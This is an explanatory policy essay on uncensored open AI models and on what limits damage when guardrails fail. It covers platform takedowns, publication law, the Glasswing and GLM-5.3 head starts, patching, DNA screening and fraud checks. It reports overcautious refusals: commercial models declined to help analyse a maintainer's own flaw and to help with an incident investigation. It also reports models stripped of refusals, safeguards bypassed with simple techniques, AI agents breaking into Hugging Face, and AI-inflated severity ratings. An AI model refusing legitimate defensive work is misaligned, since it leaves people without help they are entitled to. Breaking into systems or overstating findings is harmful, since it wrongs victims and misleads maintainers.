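Hugging Face's policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove a model or suspend an account, and users can complain about its decisions.

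In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, as well as an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 model as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

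The word "designed" causes much of the difficulty. A model without refusals can help with an attack, but its creator may have made it for security testing or because they dislike refusals. If the platform judges models by their descriptions, a creator can keep a banned model online by renaming it. If it judges them by what they can do, it will have to remove tools that defenders use, and perhaps some ordinary open models. Andy Arditi, whose research helped make it easy to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow such models.

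GitHub, the code-sharing site, has a more permissive policy. It allows software that people could use for both attack and defence, assumes that those who post it mean well, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This suits security researchers, but it means GitHub usually acts only after people have misused a tool.

When one platform removes models, users can also move them to another. In 2025, pressure from payment companies, without any new law, led the model-sharing site Civitai to ban models made to imitate real people. Users organised an archive and uploaded the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 of them.

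### Published research is harder to restrict

A paper is much less useful to a malicious person than a finished model is, and the law in most democracies also protects publishing research more strongly than supplying a product.

The main US export regulations generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain without restriction, or to research intended for publication. A company may therefore need a licence to send secret technical plans to a foreign customer, but a scientist usually doesn't need one to put a training method online. EU export rules for items with both civilian and military uses likewise exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

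It isn't always clear where basic research ends. In 2012, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier's team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The government granted the licence, and a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the requirement was lawful. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. A government can sometimes use export law to review a dangerous paper, at least in biology. But by the time *Science* published Fouchier's paper, *Nature* had already published similar work by a team led from the University of Wisconsin.

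American free-speech law makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance. The government can punish speech after the fact if it was intended to cause imminent crime and likely to do so. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows the learner intends to use it for one. An AI researcher who publishes a general method, with no criminal purpose and no particular reader in mind, is very unlikely to break these laws.

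Computer code has some of the same protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to a model's weights. Researchers can study weights, but people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks, so a court might treat them more like a machine than an essay. A law restricting the release of weights would therefore have a better chance of surviving than one restricting papers, though a developer would probably challenge it.

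Even when a court blocks a publication, the information may come out elsewhere. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. AI methods are even harder to contain, because research groups in several countries work on the same problems and some of the most detailed reports on building large models come from China. An American ban on such papers would not have covered DeepSeek's, and it would have kept American researchers from publishing improvements or warnings.

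Restrictions are more likely to work for data that are expensive to produce, such as new laboratory results on dangerous viruses. A government that pays for such experiments can make controlled access to the data a condition of the grant, so it doesn't have to block a paper after the scientists have written it.

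## What limits the damage when guardrails fail?

An attacker needs more than a model's help. A hacker needs a system with a weakness, someone making a virus needs DNA, and a fraudster needs a payment to go through. Measures that deny attackers these things work whether or not the model refuses. They can prevent most of the cyberattacks seen so far and many frauds. They offer much less protection to equipment that nobody can update, to victims of images shared in private, or to anyone once a contagious virus is spreading. Many also take months to put in place, so two developers of models that can hack tried to give defenders a head start.

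### Two attempts to buy time

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named 11 partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws itself, because much of the internet runs on software that volunteers maintain. It later gave access to 150 more organisations, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

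On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Selected security partners used the model first. They included researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as planned.

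| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got early access | About 50 organisations by late May, then 150 more | Selected security partners, mainly Chinese firms and universities |
| Serious flaws found | More than 10,000 by 22 May | 1,097 by 18 August, using Z.ai's models |
| Known fixes | 629 in open-source software by 2 November; partners have published few figures | Unknown |
| Head start | 143 days, until GLM-5.3's weights came out | 14 days |

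The 143-day figure is based on the judgment of Anthropic's researchers that GLM-5.3 was the first open model with abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's. If GLM-5.3 was weaker, defenders had more time.

### How much did defenders fix?

Companies that could fix their own code did best. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. But outsiders can't see most partners' results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it.

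Open-source projects moved much more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in these projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects, most of them without an independent check, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. But over the same two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger may be behind because Anthropic withholds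 most details until a waiting period ends. The fixes were slow, but they probably hadn't stalled.

Garrity's doubts about the quality of the findings are more convincing. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, Poireault reports. False reports take up maintainers' time that could have gone into real fixes, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

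Five months was probably long enough for well-staffed companies to fix the worst flaws that Mythos Preview found, but not to find every flaw, since GLM-5.3 later built working attacks on six newer versions of Firefox. For open-source projects, the time was too short. By convention, researchers give maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then give users about 45 more to update before publishing the details, for a total of about 135 days. Only flaws that Anthropic reported in the first eight days of the project were certain to complete this process before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

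Z.ai's two-week delay was far too short for patching the flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patches. On 18 August, Z.ai's register listed 2,436 flaws, of which 2,383 were still secret, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But Z.ai wanted the delay mainly to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that outsiders can't tell what this achieved. It can't have achieved much for the safeguards, because Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple techniques in most of their tests. The delay mattered more as a precedent, since a company known for releasing models quickly had postponed one because it was good at hacking.

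### Preparing during the capability lag

Project Glasswing is part of a broader strategy of using the capability lag to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the lag an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. She argued that governments can't hold back the spread of AI abilities forever and should concentrate on being ready for it. Pilz and colleagues make a similar case in their work on falling training costs.

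The strategy works only if developers notice a dangerous ability and warn people, and someone acts on the warning. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

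Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and the open-source results support this. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to check its claims, so the public can't easily judge whether defenders are using the time well. Nobody knows how long the lag will last, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights could end it suddenly.

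These are good reasons not to rely on preparation alone, but a head start still has some value. The strategy is weakest against threats such as a new virus, where a few months' warning isn't enough to build a defence.

### How long does a fix take to reach users?

A patch protects only the people who install it. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

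GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to turn a public Firefox fix into a working attack. Suppose that organisations became so quick that the share of exposed systems halved every week. After *t* days, the share still exposed would be

2^(−t/7)

With faster patching, 82% of organisations would still be unpatched after two days and 25% after two weeks. Most would be protected from an attack that took a month to arrive, but few from one that was ready in two days. Only automatic updates are fast enough to stop the two-day attack, and even they don't reach everyone immediately.

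Attackers didn't need AI to exploit this delay. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts that May.

AI is also increasing the number of patches. According to TechSpot (2026), developers used to fix about 500 flaws in each version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and now fix nearly 2,000. AI can help write the fixes, too. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Someone still has to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything else.

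Installing updates immediately can be risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital or a power company therefore has good reason to test an update before installing it everywhere, even though testing gives attackers more time.

Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with an open model, because secrecy then protects nobody for long. But it will put more pressure on already overwhelmed maintainers, and any flaw they can't fix in that time may become public while attackers can still exploit it.

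### Basic security

Some precautions help even before a patch exists. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed activity logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Organisations can also keep backups offline and separate their networks, so that an intruder who gets into one computer can't reach the rest. These are all standard precautions, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such precautions would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026.

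The effects of precautions, like those of layers of guardrails, multiply if they fail independently. The made-up criminal group uses AI to attack 500 companies a year and gets into 25. If each company adds three independent precautions, and each one stops two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the group gets into 25 × (1/3)³, or about one company a year. An unrestricted model lets the group attack more companies, but doesn't give it an employee's physical security key.

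The burden of basic defences is mostly staff time and inconvenience, and small organisations have the most trouble bearing it. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. That seems right for organisations that still lack these defences.

Factories, water companies and power stations are harder to protect, because some of their equipment is decades old and hard to shut down for updates. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic began a programme in October with 11 firms that protect industrial systems. Disconnecting such equipment from the internet is often the most useful precaution.

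### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An expert reviews any suspicious order. Righetti and colleagues recommend making this screening mandatory. They argue that a physical checkpoint will be harder for AI agents to get around than a digital safeguard such as data filtering.

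Screening of DNA orders is broad but incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders, is often said to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Membership is voluntary, and a buyer rejected by one supplier can try another. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the order. The US government issued rules in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

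Even suppliers that screen orders miss dangerous ones. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. This is a serious failure, although the researchers never assembled the virus, which would have taken considerable skill.

AI creates another gap in screening because it can design proteins that work like known toxins but have unfamiliar sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many of these designs. An update enabled the software to catch about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but screening has to keep improving as biological AI models improve.

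Screening is still one of the best-value safeguards available. Non-profit organisations offer the software free, so the main burdens are staff time and delays for legitimate researchers. It protects everyone, including people in countries that don't require it. It works best against novices, because even with an unrestricted model they still have to obtain the DNA. It does little against a state with its own equipment or a scientist who already has a dangerous sample, and it does nothing about chemical weapons.

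### Payments, platforms and police

AI can write a convincing scam message or imitate a relative's voice, but the fraudster still has to get paid. A bank can look for an unusual amount or a new recipient without knowing how the fraudster persuaded the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. Banks can also hold such a payment for up to three extra days while they investigate.

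One of Anthropic's partner banks used the AI model Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. More simply, businesses can call whoever requested a payment back on a known number before sending the money. These checks delay some honest payments, and they do little for victims who pay in cryptocurrency or gift cards.

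Sexual images are harder to stop because the harm doesn't depend on a payment. Websites can recognise copies of a known image by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Rescorla notes that software can detect some AI-generated images of child abuse, though imperfectly. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This limits how far an image spreads, but people can copy it in seconds, well before the platform has to remove it.

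Police do better against people who distribute abuse images widely. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in a case led by Danish police. The main suspect ran a website where customers paid to see AI-generated images of child abuse. A business like this needs customers and payments, which investigators can trace even if the model runs offline. A person who shares an image in one encrypted chat leaves much less evidence, and police may never find out unless someone in the chat reports it.

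### Do defenders need open models?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios. Cornelißen mentions a similar case in August, when a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software. These cases are weak evidence about how much open models help defenders in general. Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff and a business that depends on open models. Even the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes. A computer that can run a medium-quality version costs about €10,000. Many organisations could afford that, but they would also need someone who knows how to use the model during an attack.

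This supports SaferAI's objection, reported by The Next Web, that the benefits to defenders are overstated. A hospital may need a budget, approval and training before it can use a new model.

Hosted models can meet part of defenders' needs. Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, and in October it combined this programme with Project Glasswing into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). This helps defenders without giving the same model to every attacker, though it can't help an organisation that isn't allowed to send its data abroad. Defenders should use the open models that already exist, since attackers have them anyway, but that is not a strong reason to release a more dangerous one.

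### Where no measure is adequate

The table judges each measure against an attacker whose model refuses nothing.

| Measure | Main cost | Whom it protects best | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | Most people wait for its benefits | Early users and their customers | Until a similar open model appears |
| Faster patching | Staff time and occasional faulty updates | People with automatic updates | Yes, but only for known flaws |
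| Basic security | Staff time and inconvenience | Organisations that can afford the staff | Mostly, so far |
| DNA screening | Delays for researchers | Everyone | Against many novices, less against experts |
| Payment checks | Delayed payments and refunds | Bank customers | Yes, for bank transfers |
| Removing images | Moderation and some wrongful removals | Victims whose images are on cooperating sites | Partly, after the harm has begun |
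| Open models for defence | Attackers get them too | Organisations with skilled staff | Partly |

Nothing in the table fully protects a water company that depends on an old controller it cannot update or disconnect. The company can watch the controller closely and prepare to run the pumps by hand. A teenager whose classmates pass around a fake image in a private chat has even less protection, because no platform checks the image and the harm is immediate.

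Defences that limit damage are weakest against a contagious virus that has already escaped. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But no Western country authorised a COVID-19 vaccine until December, after more than a million people had died. An engineered virus could spread faster or kill a larger share of those it infected, so the best chance to stop it is before anyone makes it.
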